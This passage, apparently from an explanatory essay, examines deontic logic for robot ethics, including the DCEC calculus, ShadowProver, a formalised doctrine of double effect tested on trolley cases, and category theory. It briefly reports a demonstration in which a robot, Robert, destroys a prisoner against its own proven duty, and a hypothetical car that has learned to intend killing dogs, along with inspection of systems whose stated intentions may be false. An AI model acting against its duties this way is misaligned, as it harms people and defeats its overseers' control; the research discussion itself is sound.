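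The robot still has to get from these conditional duties to a decision. Suppose it knows that Jones is not operating, and its job includes passing on messages about surgery. It could use factual detachment, which reasons from the facts. Jones is not operating, and if he is not, the patient ought not to be told that he will, so the patient ought not to be told. Or it could use deontic detachment, which reasons from the duties. Jones ought to operate, and if he does, he ought to tell the patient, so the patient ought to be told. If a logic allows both kinds of detachment, both conclusions follow and the contradiction returns.

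Hansson's semantics allows only deontic detachment. Ot is true even on a night when Jones has gone home, because the best world is still the one where he operates and says so. A robot acting on Ot would tell a patient to expect an operation that nobody will perform.

Many supporters of the two-place operator therefore add a restricted form of factual detachment, which applies only when the condition is settled. The restriction makes sense because, while Jones can still change his mind, he ought to operate and to tell the patient, and his present reluctance does not release him from either duty. But the overseers must decide when his absence becomes settled. It might be when he refuses, when he leaves the building, or when it is too late for surgery to save the patient.

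The restricted rule also has the awkward consequence that once Jones's failure to operate is settled, he ought not to operate (O¬s). This is because O(¬s | ¬s) is true on any ranking, as Jones fails to operate in all the best worlds where he fails to operate. Similarly, agents in Horty's logic ought to see to whatever is settled. The robot now gives the patient the right message, but it can no longer derive that Jones had a duty and broke it. To report the lapse, it needs a separate record.

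José Carmo and Andrew Jones build that record into the logic by distinguishing ideal obligations from actual ones. Ideally, Jones ought to operate and tell the patient, but actually he ought not to tell. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, a person's actual obligations in their system depend on what that person has decided to do, so Jones could shed an actual duty simply by deciding not to fulfil it. Bjørn Kjos-Hanssen also found a conflict between some of the system's conditions in 2017. Carmo and Jones published a revised version in 2022, but *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (2026) finds a limited form of explosion even in the latest version.

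Ranking worlds also blocks some useful inferences. Suppose R2 ought to deliver a painkiller on time. It does not follow that R2 ought to deliver it on time if it is raining, because the best worlds may all be dry, and the duty then implies nothing about the best wet ones. Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)*, observes that duties would be useless as cues for action if they could never be extended to more specific circumstances. Overseers would have to write a separate duty for rain, for Tuesdays and for every other condition under which R2 might work. But a logic that always allowed the extension would leave no room for exceptions.

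### Rules that give way to other rules

A defeasible rule holds unless something overrides it, so a robot may withdraw a conclusion when it learns more. Horty gives the example of table manners. You ought not to eat with your fingers, you ought to put your napkin on your lap, and if you are served asparagus, you ought to eat it with your fingers. When asparagus is served, the asparagus rule overrides the rule against using fingers because it is more specific, but the napkin rule still applies.

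The ranking of worlds from the surgery example gives the wrong answer here. If nobody eats with their fingers in the best worlds, and everybody does in the best worlds with asparagus, then the best worlds contain no asparagus. It follows that you ought not to be served any, which is absurd. Parent avoids this by using two rankings, one for how good a world is and one for how normal it is. Asparagus can then be unusual without being regrettable, and a diner who obeys the asparagus rule no longer counts as violating the general one. The drawback is that people have to write and maintain a second set of rules, about what normally happens.

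Defeasible rules give the robot in the surgery example a usable answer. In a system that Daniel Bonevac proposed in 1998, factual detachment takes precedence. The robot provisionally concludes that Jones ought to tell the patient, learns that he is not operating, and concludes instead that he ought not to tell the patient. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this may misdescribe the case, because it treats a broken duty as if another duty had overridden it. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025), which uses a version of Chisholm's example with a manager and a budget, lets a rule impose a duty only if the duty is consistent with the known facts. Applied to the surgery, this check would also remove Jones's duty to operate, because the robot knows that he is not operating. A hospital robot that used it would have trouble detecting misconduct, because each violation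 would remove the duty being violated.

The difference between breaking a duty and overriding it matters even more in James Forrester's 1984 example: do not kill, but if you do kill, kill gently. The second rule is more specific than the first. If specificity were enough to override a rule, anyone who killed would be exempt from the ban on killing. Parent therefore also requires that the two rules demand incompatible things, and that it be possible to obey the general rule while the specific rule's condition holds. The asparagus rule can override because a diner who is served asparagus can still keep their fingers clean. The rule about gentle killing can't, because it applies only when someone kills, which already breaks the general rule.

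No rule in the surgery example overrides another under this definition. Operating is compatible with saying nothing, so the duty of silence does not override the duty to operate. One rule applies if Jones operates and another if he does not, so neither is more specific than the other. Jones has therefore breached his duty to operate.

Specificity cannot settle every conflict either. If someone has promised to meet a friend for lunch and their child starts choking, they should take the child to hospital, but the duty to the child is not a special case of the duty to keep lunch appointments. It is more important, and a robot will treat it that way only if people write that priority into its code.

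### Two soldiers and one health pack

Bringsjord's RAIR Lab programmed a simulated robot with a duty to give health packs to injured soldiers, then presented it with two injured soldiers and one pack. The lab wanted to avoid the outcome of a demonstration by Alan Winfield and colleagues, in which a robot with two humans to save could not decide between them and saved neither. The lab's robot reasons in DCEC, a logic that can express obligations. It recognises the dilemma and looks for a creative solution, such as splitting the pack. If giving each soldier half would satisfy its duties well enough, it splits the pack. Otherwise, it forces itself to choose.

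The difficulty of the choice depends on the injuries. If one soldier is bleeding to death and the other has a sprained wrist, the duties conflict, but a ranking of casualties resolves the conflict. Armies write such rankings in advance. A US Army manual sorts casualties into categories such as "minimal", for those who need little treatment and can soon return to duty, and "expectant", for those whom only complicated and prolonged treatment might save. At present the "immediate" cases come first. A paper from the Simons Center (2026) describes proposals to start instead, in a large-scale war, with the soldiers who can return to duty soonest. The robot gives the pack to the bleeding soldier under the current ranking but may well give it to the one with the sprained wrist under the proposed ranking. A prover can apply either ranking but can't determine which one to use.

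Now suppose both soldiers have the same wound and the same chances. Ranking the rules does not help, because both duties come from the same rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* discusses the best-known case of this kind, from William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*. A guard in a Nazi camp tells Sophie to choose which of her two children will die, and says both will die if she refuses.

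The soldiers' case is not a conflict in SDL. The duties to treat each soldier imply a duty to treat both, which is consistent because SDL cannot express that the robot has only one pack. Adding the principle that "ought" implies "can" produces a contradiction. The robot ought to treat both soldiers, but because it cannot, it is also not the case that it ought to. Philosophers disagree about which assumption to reject.

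Philosophers who deny that genuine dilemmas exist reject the two separate duties. Kant, Mill and W. D. Ross all assumed that an adequate moral theory would not demand the impossible, and on this view a code that does so is incomplete or badly stated. It should instead contain a single duty to treat one soldier or the other. Most people think this way about a swimmer who can rescue only one of two drowning strangers, and they don't accuse the swimmer of wrongdoing for failing to save the second. The revised duty has the same "or" that looked absurd in Alf Ross's paradox, but here either option is acceptable.

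Others hold that both duties survive, and that a logic which rules this out misdescribes morality. Bernard Williams rejected the rule that combines two duties into one duty to do both, which is enough to block the contradiction. Williams and Ruth Marcus also appealed to what people feel afterwards. Sophie will feel guilty whichever child she saves, and we would think less of her if she did not. If guilt is appropriate only for those who have done wrong, then she does wrong either way. Critics, including McConnell (1978) in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*, reply that this argument assumes its conclusion. An army medic who amputates a leg without enough anaesthetic will bitterly regret the pain but has done nothing wrong, and perhaps Sophie ought to feel regret of that kind, however extreme, rather than guilt. The critics seem to me right that the feelings alone cannot show which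 description is correct.

Marcus calls a set of rules consistent if there is some possible world where people can obey all of them in all circumstances. The rule "give every injured soldier a health pack" passes this test, because there could be a world that always has enough packs. A model finder that looked only for a situation in which the robot obeys the whole code would find one and report no problem. To find the dilemma that arises when packs run short before the robot faces it, overseers have to test the code together with facts about shortages.

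The 2006 conditions do not resolve the conflict. Their exception for ties and conflicts excuses the robot for leaving one soldier untreated but does not require it to treat the other. The robot needs a further rule for that, even if Williams and Marcus are right. Bobier and Hurst (2024), in *Battlefield Triage*, consider a medic who must choose between treating a comrade and an enemy combatant. They regard the situation as a moral tragedy in which no choice is free from blame, but still argue that there are reasons to treat one's own soldier first.

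## Can logic handle intention and side effects?

The medic in that example leaves one soldier untreated but injures nobody. Cases are harder when helping one person means harming someone. Suppose a doctor gives a dying patient a large dose of morphine to relieve pain, knowing it will shorten the patient's life, while a second doctor gives another patient the same dose in order to kill. Both patients stop suffering and die, yet many people would excuse the first doctor and condemn the second. One possible reason is the doctrine of double effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even if causing the same harm as a means to that end would be wrong.

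A logic of "ought" alone cannot distinguish the two doctors. In Horty's logic, an agent sees to everything that its action guarantees. If the dose guarantees both relief and death, each doctor sees to both, and MADL has no formula that is true of one doctor and false of the other. Both doctors therefore break any code that forbids doctors to see to a patient's death, and removing that rule excuses them both. Engineers could add "intends" as an ordinary predicate, but it would mean nothing until they also wrote rules connecting it to what the doctor believes and does.

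### The deontic cognitive event calculus

Bringsjord's group wrote such rules into the deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC), the logic used by the robot with two injured soldiers and one health pack. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, use it to turn the doctrine into conditions that a theorem prover can check. Most of its operators name an agent and a time:

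| Formula | In words |
|---|---|
| P(a, t, φ) | Agent a perceives at time t that φ |
| K(a, t, φ) | a knows at t that φ |
| B(a, t, φ) | a believes at t that φ |
| D(a, t, φ) | a desires at t that φ |
| I(a, t, φ) | a intends at t that φ |
| S(a, b, t, φ) | a tells b at t that φ |
| C(t, φ) | It is common knowledge at t that φ |
| O(a, t, φ, χ) | If φ, then a ought at t to do χ |

The operators can be nested, so the logic can express that a robot knows that a nurse believes a patient is asleep. The obligation operator also takes a condition, like the two-place operators that logicians use to avoid Chisholm's paradox.

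The core of DCEC is the event calculus, an older theory of events and time written in first-order logic. It uses fluents, which are states that can start and stop, such as a patient being asleep. Events initiate some fluents and terminate others, and a fluent persists until some event ends it. If a nurse gives a sedative at nine o'clock, the prover can conclude that the patient is still asleep at ten. If the robot then learns that an alarm went off at half past nine, it withdraws the conclusion. The robot needs the event calculus to work out the effects of an action before it can sort them into good and bad.

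SDL and Horty's logic explain "ought" by describing possible worlds or histories. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord reject possible worlds and let the rules of proof fix what the operators mean. Some of the rules are:

- If an agent perceives something, it knows it. If it knows something, it believes it, and the thing is true.
- An agent knows everything that follows from what it knows, and likewise for belief.
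- If one agent tells another something, the hearer believes that the speaker believes it.
- If an agent believes that a condition holds, believes that the condition obliges it to act, and really does have that obligation, then it knows that it intends to act.

The second rule describes an ideal reasoner, since nobody knows all the consequences of what they know. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest that it fits deliberate agents such as organisations better than ordinary people. Giving up possible worlds also makes it harder to confirm that something is unprovable. In the hospital example, a counter-model showed exactly why code O did not ensure the best outcome, but DCEC provides no counter-model when a proof involving belief or intention fails.

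The last rule in the list recalls the hospital proof, which needed an extra premise to get from what the robots ought to do to what they do. Bringsjord and Giancola (2019), in *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us*, list a further rule under which an agent that intends an action perceives itself performing it. For an action due immediately, the rules together imply that a robot that correctly believes it ought to act will intend to act, perceive itself acting, know that it is acting, and therefore act. The logic now includes as a rule what the hospital proof assumed about two particular robots. Making the assumption a rule gives it no more support, because a rule of inference cannot ensure that a robot's hardware carries out the action.

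### How ShadowProver finds a proof

A prover for DCEC has to treat knowledge and belief with care. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord show what happens if it handles "knows" as an ordinary predicate. A detective, a, knows that the owner of the knife is the killer but does not know that this is Moe:

1. K(a, Killer(owner(knife))). Given.
2. ¬K(a, Killer(moe)). Given.
3. moe = owner(knife). Given.
4. K(a, Killer(moe)). From lines 1 and 3, replacing one name with another for the same person.
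5. Contradiction, from lines 2 and 4.

The story is consistent, since detectives are often in this position. The mistake is in step 4. First-order logic allows swapping two names for the same thing, but inside "knows that" the swap can turn a true statement into a false one. A second method avoids this mistake by encoding the whole proof system in first-order logic, with formulas as objects that the prover reasons about. This method is accurate, but Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say it can be "excruciatingly slow".

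Their own prover, ShadowProver, hides the dangerous formulas instead. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, set out the procedure for a small fragment of DCEC with operators for belief, obligation and goals:

1. Replace each formula that begins with one of these operators by a sentence letter of its own, its "shadow".
2. Give the result to an ordinary first-order prover. If it finds a proof, stop.
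3. Otherwise, return to the original formulas, apply the rules for belief and obligation, and add whatever follows.
4. If nothing new follows, report failure. If something does, go back to step 1.

In the detective story, line 1 becomes one letter and the formula that line 2 negates becomes another. The first-order prover treats each letter as a single unit, so it can't substitute one name for the other within the original formulas.

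For example, suppose a robot believes its patient is in pain and believes that, if so, it ought to fetch a painkiller. Suppose also that the drug cabinet unlocks whenever the robot has the goal of fetching a painkiller. In the first round of the loop, the prover has only two unrelated letters and a conditional, so it cannot prove that the cabinet unlocks. The rule for obligation then gives the robot its goal. In the second round, the letter for that goal matches the "if" part of the conditional, so the prover can show in one step that the cabinet unlocks.

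Govindarajulu and colleagues leave for future work the proofs that the algorithm is sound and complete. Soundness means that it never proves something that does not follow, and completeness means that it finds a proof whenever one exists. They also require a reasoner to produce understandable explanations, but the first-order steps in their fragment use resolution, which Bringsjord's group rejected in 2006 as too hard to read.

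### The conditions of double effect

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord begin with an informal version of the doctrine. An action complies with it if:

- the action is not forbidden;
- its net benefit exceeds some positive amount γ (gamma);
- the agent intends only the good effects and none of the bad ones;
- the bad effects are not a means to the good ones;
- and, if there are bad effects, the agent would rather be in a different situation where the action was unnecessary.

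They then formalise all but the last. Γ is all the recorded information about the world, σ the situation, α the action, t the time of acting and H the horizon, the last moment whose effects count. Every fluent has a numerical utility, positive for good and negative for bad. An action also does good by ending a bad state and harm by ending a good one.

| Clause | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
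| F1 | The action is not forbidden | Γ ⊬ O(a, t, σ, ¬happens(action(a, α), t)) |
| F2 | The benefit is large enough | Γ proves that the utility of what the action starts, minus the utility of what it ends, exceeds γ when added up over all moments from t + 1 to H |
| F3a | The agent intends some good effect | Γ ⊢ I(a, t, Holds(g, y)) for some good effect g and later moment y, and F2 still holds if the other good effects are ignored |
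| F3b | The agent intends no bad effect | Γ ⊬ I(a, t, Holds(b, y)) for every bad effect b and later moment y |
| F4 | No harm is a means to a benefit | Γ proves, for every bad effect and every good one, that the first is not a means to the second |

(F1 appears here in corrected form.) The clauses combine two kinds of ethical theory in one test. F1 comes from duty-based ethics, and F2 requires utilitarian numbers, which the hospital example did not need. Somebody has to supply those numbers, but Govindarajulu and Bringsjord assume they exist.

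F4 needs a definition of "means", which neither the event calculus nor DCEC had. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord propose a thought experiment in which we delete from Γ every formula that mentions anything involved in the harmful effect. If the good effect then fails, the harm was a means to it, and if it still occurs, the harm was only a side effect. The good effect must also hold at a later moment than the harm.

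The test gives a sensible result for the plan to end H1's life support to get her organs. The harm is her death, which involves H1. If we delete every formula about H1, there are no organs for the patients on the waiting lists. Her death is therefore a means to saving them, and F4 rules out the plan without an overseer having to write a special rule about organs.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord defend their choice of this doctrine by citing a 2007 study by Marc Hauser and colleagues, in which people's choices in moral dilemmas followed it regardless of their background. But they also cite a 2015 experiment by Bertram Malle and colleagues, which found that people judge such dilemmas differently when a robot is acting. If so, the 2007 study is weaker evidence about what people want from robots than it seems.

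### The switch and the footbridge

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested the clauses on two well-known trolley problems. In both, a runaway trolley is heading for two people, P1 and P2, who can't get out of the way. In the first, the agent can switch the trolley to another track, where it will kill a third person, P3. In the second, the agent can stop the trolley only by pushing P3 in front of it, which will kill P3. Most people accept the switch and reject the push, although each kills one person and saves two.

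The simulation divides the tracks into numbered positions. P1 and P2 are at positions 4 and 5 of the main track. In the switch case, the trolley can leave the main track at position 3, and P3 stands at position 3 of the side track. In the footbridge case, the agent pushes P3 onto position 3 of the main track. A death has utility −1, everything else has utility 0, and the threshold γ is 0.5.

The clauses then work out as follows:

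1. **F1.** No formula on file forbids switching or pushing, so both actions pass.
2. **F2.** In each case the action causes one death and prevents two, for a net benefit of −1 + 2 = 1 at each moment counted. This is above 0.5, so both pass.
3. **F3a.** Γ contains an obligation to save P1 and P2. The agent knows its situation and believes it has the obligation, so by the rule linking obligation to intention it intends that neither of them dies. Both actions pass.
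4. **F3b.** Nothing on file implies that the agent intends P3's death, even when it pushes. Both pass.
5. **F4.** Delete every formula that mentions P3. The switch still diverts the trolley and P1 and P2 survive, so P3's death was a side effect. On the footbridge, nothing now stands in the trolley's way and P1 and P2 die, so P3's death was a means. Only the switch passes.

F2 gives this result only if the two prevented deaths count among the states that the action ends, although neither person is dead yet. The effect of the threshold γ also depends on the horizon H, because the benefit is added up over every moment up to H. Saving two lives while losing one scores 1 over one moment and 100 over a hundred, so even a threshold of 50 permits flipping the switch if the overseers look far enough ahead. They therefore have to choose γ and H together.

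Govindarajulu and Bringsjord wrote the obligation to save P1 and P2 by hand. They would have preferred the agent to derive it from something more basic, but they point out that experimenters also tell human subjects to save the two people.

They first simulated what would happen with and without the action:

| | Formulas in Γ | No action | Action performed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 39 | 0.591 s | 1.116 s |
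| Footbridge | 38 | 0.602 s | 0.801 s |

ShadowProver then took 0.57 seconds to check F1, F3a and F3b for both cases together. It took 0.49 seconds to show that F4 holds for the switch and 0.055 seconds to show that it fails for the push. These times are short enough for many decisions, though not for the last seconds before a collision. About forty formulas described the world in these tests, whereas in 2006 the group had planned for millions.

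### Two misprinted formulas

In the preprint, F1 has an extra negation: Γ ⊬ ¬O(a, t, σ, ¬happens(action(a, α), t)). The part after the ⊬ means that the agent has no duty to refrain from the action, so the action is permitted. As printed, then, an action passes only if nobody can prove that it is permitted. If the overseers had explicitly permitted switching trolleys, the switch would fail, and a forbidden action would pass as long as the code was consistent.

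There are two ways to correct this. Removing the negation gives the version in the table above, in which an action passes unless the code forbids it. Removing the stroke through the ⊬ instead gives Γ ⊢ ¬O(…), in which an action passes only if the robot can prove that it is permitted. The surrounding description, "not forbidden", fits both versions. If a code doesn't cover trolleys, the first version allows flipping the switch and the second blocks it. The second is closer to the 2006 method.

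The slip in the definition of "means" is easier to settle. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord write ⊗(Γ, θ) for what remains of Γ after deleting every formula that mentions anything in the set θ. The test should depend on what follows from this remainder, but the printed definition uses Γ − ⊗(Γ, θ), which contains exactly the formulas that should have been deleted. The conference version appears to have the same subtraction.

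Taken literally, the formula would limit the prover to statements about P3 when it analyzes the footbridge case. Those statements include neither a general law about trolleys nor the positions of P1 and P2, so the prover could not derive their deaths. P3's death would then not count as a means, and the push would be permitted. But the simulation rejected the push, and the accompanying explanation describes the deletion correctly, so the error is probably in the text and not in the software. Even so, a robot built from the published formula would push P3, even though all its proofs would be valid.

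### Where the test for "means" fails

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call their definition "far from perfect" and give an example of where it goes wrong. The test works if someone breaks a window by throwing a stone. Without the stone the window stays whole, so the throw was a means to the breakage. But if someone hits the window with a bat, the event involves both the bat and the window, so the test removes both, and a window that isn't there does not break. The result is still "means", but it would be the same even if the bat were too soft to break the window.

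This does little harm in the window case, where the answer happens to be right, but it would be serious in a hospital. Suppose R2 gives H2 a painkiller that also causes a mild rash. The rash involves H2, so the test deletes every formula about H2, including the one from which her pain relief follows. If she is still free of pain after the rash appears, the test classifies the rash as a means to the relief, and F4 forbids the drug. The same problem affects almost any treatment whose benefits and side effects fall on one patient, including the doctor's morphine, the kind of case for which people most often invoke the doctrine.

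Removing whole people does help with the old philosophical problem of closeness. Someone who pushes P3 could say that they needed only P3's body on the track and that the death was an unwanted side effect, since the trolley would have stopped even if P3 had survived. This excuse would work if the test deleted only the death, but it fails under the entity test, which removes the body as well.

Omitting the last informal condition, about regretting the situation, also has practical consequences. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord left it out because it requires reasoning about what the agent would prefer if things were different, which is hard to compute. They interpret it to mean that the action is unavoidable, which no other clause requires. Suppose the trolley has a working brake within the agent's reach. Switching the trolley onto P3 still satisfies F1 to F4, because those clauses apply only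 to switching and involve no comparison with braking. The version of the doctrine in the *New Catholic Encyclopedia*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, includes the missing rule that an agent who could attain the good effect without the bad one should do so.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also claim to cover the doctrine of triple effect, which Frances Kamm proposed for a variant of the switch case. In the variant, the side track loops back to the main one, so the trolley will still kill the two people unless it hits P3 and stops. Many people accept this switch even though P3 is now a means to saving the others. Kamm's doctrine, as Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe it, allows harm as a means if the agent does not intend it. The obvious way to get this from their clauses is to drop F4 and keep F3b, but the robot would then be allowed to push P3 off the footbridge, because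 F4 was the only clause that ruled out the push in their simulations. To allow the switch in the loop case and still forbid the push, the prover would need an account of intention that goes beyond "whatever follows from the agent's obligations".

### Checking a system that somebody else built

The clauses can also be added as a check on a system that doesn't use logic, such as a neural network. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argue that an inspector needs to know what the system intends, as well as what it does and how it values outcomes. They imagine two self-driving cars, each of which must hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog. The first car complies with the doctrine because it wanted only to spare the person. The second violates it because it has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can.

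The example shows that the doctrine is better suited to judging a system than to controlling one from moment to moment. The second car has no compliant action. Hitting the dog violates the doctrine because of the car's intention, and hitting the person violates it because it does more harm than good. A filter that blocked non-compliant actions would block every option. Engineers who learned about the car's intention would do better to take the car off the road.

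An inspector can't infer a system's intentions from a table of utilities. Winning a million dollars has high utility for most people, but few of them intend to win it, because they know how unlikely it is. The inspector therefore needs direct access to the system's intentions and to what it is forbidden to do. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call this the gray box requirement. They consider it impossible to verify a pure black box, which takes in observations and puts out actions. An inspector could ask such a system to state its intentions, but the check would then depend on its answers being true.

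They sketch how two common kinds of system might meet the requirement. One is a planner in the style of STRIPS, a classic program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a stated goal. The planner's intention is that goal. An effect counts as a means to a later result if it is a precondition of an action that comes before the one producing the result. This definition is too broad. If a robot spills water, mops the floor and then delivers a drug, the spill counts as a means to delivering the drug, because the wet floor is a precondition of mopping and mopping comes before the delivery.

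The other is a system that maximises a reward while uncertain about the state of the world, which engineers model as a partially observable Markov decision process. Such a system usually treats each state as an indivisible whole. Its designers would have to break states into separate variables, to distinguish good effects from bad, and add the intentions that the inspector wants to see by naming certain states as goals.

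None of these clauses allows for uncertainty, although a real driver rarely knows exactly who will be hurt. The group began to address this in *Strength Factors* (2017), a system for handling uncertainty in this family of logics.

### Self-sacrifice, weakness of will and other theories

The doctrine as formalised forbids a robot to throw itself in front of the trolley, because its own destruction would be a means to saving the others. Govindarajulu and colleagues present a revised version that waives the ban on harmful means when the agent knows that the harm falls only on itself. The robot must therefore know that it will itself be destroyed. Knowing that R1 will be destroyed is not enough, since a robot might not realise that it is R1. The small fragment for which they describe the proof algorithm cannot yet express this kind of knowledge. The revised version also replaces some conditions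 about facts with conditions about beliefs. For example, the agent must believe that the action is not forbidden, but the action need not actually be permitted.

In 2014 Bringsjord and three colleagues used DCEC to define weakness of will, or akrasia. Bringsjord and Giancola reproduce the definition, which has eight conditions. Roughly, an agent believes that it ought to do one thing, desires to do another, and knows that it cannot do both. The desire overrides the belief, the agent does the forbidden thing because of the desire, and it later believes that it ought to have done the other. The "because" works much like the test for means. The prover can derive that the agent acts if the desire is among its premises, but not otherwise.

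The demonstration features Robert, a small humanoid robot ordered to detain any "sparkbot", a type of enemy robot. In one sequence, Robert proves that it ought not to destroy its prisoner, then destroys it in revenge for once being knocked over by a sparkbot. In another, an ethical control layer connected to its operating system stops Robert from destroying the prisoner. In the team's story, engineers give Robert a module for self-defence and later another for handling prisoners. Each is harmless alone, but together they unintentionally produce behaviour that looks like revenge.

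This definition fits poorly with DCEC's own rules, which leave little room to describe a robot that knowingly fails in its duty. If Robert has a duty to spare its prisoner, and believes both that it has this duty and that the condition triggering it holds, then the rule linking obligation to intention implies that Robert intends to spare the prisoner. The rule linking intention to action then implies that it does. Robert can therefore be weak-willed only if one of those premises is missing at the crucial moment, or if its files contradict each other.

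The group has applied the approach to other ethical theories. Bringsjord and Joshua Taylor published a version for divine-command ethics in 2012, under which right and wrong depend on what God commands. In 2018 Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Rikhiya Ghosh formalised a form of virtue ethics in which an agent acquires virtue by learning. Bringsjord has extended the usual scale of forbidden, neutral and obligatory actions to include "heroic" ones, which go beyond duty. In one simulation a robot knows that it has no duty to dive to rescue someone, that the payoff of diving is above a set threshold, and that the payoff of not diving is below it. The prover derives that the dive is heroic, that the robot intends it, and that the robot dives.

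### Locking a gun

The group's most ambitious proposal is an AI that locks guns to prevent shootings. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, present it as a "blue-sky" idea and support it with two admittedly simple simulations. In the first, a man is about to shoot innocent people, and the AI locks his gun. In the second, a police officer is about to shoot the attacker, which will kill him and save four other officers, and the AI does not lock the officer's gun.

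To lock the first gun for ethical reasons, the prover needs the premise that killing someone is wrong because it prevents them from achieving any of their remaining goals. In DCEC, x prevents y from achieving a goal when x knows that y desires and intends the goal, knows that y plans an action that will achieve it unless x interferes, knows that x's own action will block the goal, and performs that action. Preventing other people from achieving their goals is forbidden unless the doctrine of double effect permits it. On an ordinary laptop, ShadowProver proved in less than a second that the first gun must lock, and in three seconds that the second must not.

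The premise covers more cases than its purpose requires. An AI that locks a gun also prevents the attacker from achieving a goal and meets all four conditions of the definition, so its own action is forbidden unless double effect excuses it too. But a gunman who fires into a crowd of strangers may know nothing about their goals or plans, in which case his action does not count as "preventing" under the definition.

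The second simulation also raises a question about the 2017 test for means. The harm is the attacker's death, so the test deletes every formula about the attacker. Without the attacker there is no threat, so the four officers survive and the test counts the death as a side effect. Most people would agree that the officer may shoot. But the test protects only people whose presence is useful, so it would give the same answer for anyone whose presence endangers others, including an innocent person with a deadly infection.

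One objection is that illegal manufacturers would sell guns without the AI. Bringsjord and colleagues reply that the AI could also watch from outside the weapon, for instance through sensors across a city. Another objection is that hackers would remove the AI, and they reply that engineers could build it into the hardware. In either case, the AI must be able to find out what the person holding the gun intends. This is the gray box requirement again, now applied to a human being, whose intentions engineers cannot read from stored data.

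## What does category theory add?

In the work of Bringsjord's group described so far, people choose a logic and the robot reasons inside it, which is a handicap when the logic itself is at fault. Surgeons do sometimes neglect their duties, so anyone who sees SDL derive a contradiction from the story of the surgeon who does not operate will blame SDL. A robot that can only apply SDL's rules can't reach that conclusion. In their 2006 method, Bringsjord and colleagues left it to the human overseers to investigate.

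Bringsjord, Taylor and colleagues (2011), in *Piagetian Roboethics via Category Theory*, propose to give robots some of this ability, so that they reason "over, rather than merely in, logical systems". Such a system might formalise a code of conduct for military robots. A robot reasons in SDL when it derives one duty from another by SDL's rules. It reasons over SDL when it treats the whole system as an object, for instance by comparing it with a rival or translating its proofs into another logic. The subtitle refers to decisions "guaranteed to be ethically correct", but Bringsjord and colleagues describe the work as an approach, not as final results.

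### Piaget's stages

The inspiration is the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who held that children's thinking develops through four stages, which *Self-Evolvability for Cognitive Systems* lists as sensory-motor, preoperational, concrete operational and formal. Babies explore the world by moving and sensing. From about the age of two, children use words and images, but their reasoning is unreliable. From about seven, they reason well about things in front of them and know that pouring water into a narrower glass does not change the amount. From about eleven, they can also reason about possibilities. Bärbel Inhelder and Piaget gave children a pendulum and asked what makes it swing faster. Younger children changed the string and the weight together and drew the wrong conclusion, while adolescents at the formal stage listed the possible causes and varied one at a time.

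Piaget also allowed for thinking beyond the fourth stage. He suggested that constructing systems of axioms is to formal reasoning what formal reasoning is to concrete operations. A child reasons about water and glasses, an adolescent about hypotheses, and a logician about whole systems, asking for example what SDL would be like without axiom A3.

Bringsjord, whom the 2011 chapter calls "an avowed Piagetian", believes that people who make ethical decisions rigorously rely on mappings from one structure to another. *Self-Evolvability for Cognitive Systems*, which cites a 2005 work by Yang and Bringsjord, gives a related reason. A machine confined to the formal stage may fail because its code recommends actions for a situation that needs a completely different code. If an army sends a robot with combat rules to guard a refugee camp, its prover may work perfectly but derive every action from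 the wrong rules.

Researchers dispute whether people reach Piaget's formal stage. In Peter Wason's 1966 selection task, people see four cards showing, say, E, K, 4 and 7. They must say which cards to turn over to test the rule that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule, but most people get it wrong. *In Defense of the Neo-Piagetian Approach* (Licato and Bringsjord, 2011) concedes that Piaget and Inhelder were too optimistic about people with little education. It defends the weaker claim that normal, well-nurtured and "sufficiently educated" people come to reason at the level of elementary first-order logic, whatever the topic. Licato and Bringsjord have in mind someone like an AI researcher who has mastered a comprehensive textbook. Their claim is hard to refute, because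 one can always blame a failure on too little education.

It might be a good idea to build a robot that reasons over logical systems even if no human does. Piaget's work gives a reason to try, but the proposal still has to work mathematically.

### Formulas as objects, proofs as arrows

Category theory is the branch of mathematics that studies structures through the maps between them. A category consists of objects and arrows, and each arrow runs from one object to another. The notation f: A → B means that f is an arrow from A to B. (After a colon, → marks an arrow. Inside a formula it still means "if … then".) A category also has to meet these conditions:

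- If f runs from A to B and g runs from B to C, there is a composite arrow g ∘ f from A to C, which one can read as "f, then g".
- Every object has an identity arrow to itself, and composing any arrow with an identity leaves it unchanged.
- When three arrows follow one another, it makes no difference which neighbouring pair one composes first, so h ∘ (g ∘ f) = (h ∘ g) ∘ f.

Almost anything can serve as the objects and arrows of a category. In *An Exploration in Fluid Logics*, Taylor (2014) gives the example of a category with one object, whose arrows are the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Composing two arrows means adding them, and the identity arrow is 0.

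Joshua Taylor, a co-author of the 2011 chapter, wrote this dissertation under Bringsjord's supervision. It explains how to treat a logic as a category, an idea that Joachim Lambek pioneered in the 1960s:

| In a category | In a logic |
|---|---|
| Object A | A formula |
| Arrow f: A → B | A proof of B from A |
| Identity arrow on A | The proof of A from itself |
| Composite g ∘ f | A proof of B from A, followed by a proof of C from B |
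| Arrow from ⊤ to A | A proof of A from no assumptions (⊤ is a formula that is always true) |

Mathematicians compose proofs whenever they cite a known theorem instead of proving it again. Taylor also mentions computer scientists who prove a result on the assumption that P ≠ NP, an unproved conjecture. If somebody proves the conjecture, composing the two proofs will turn the result into a theorem.

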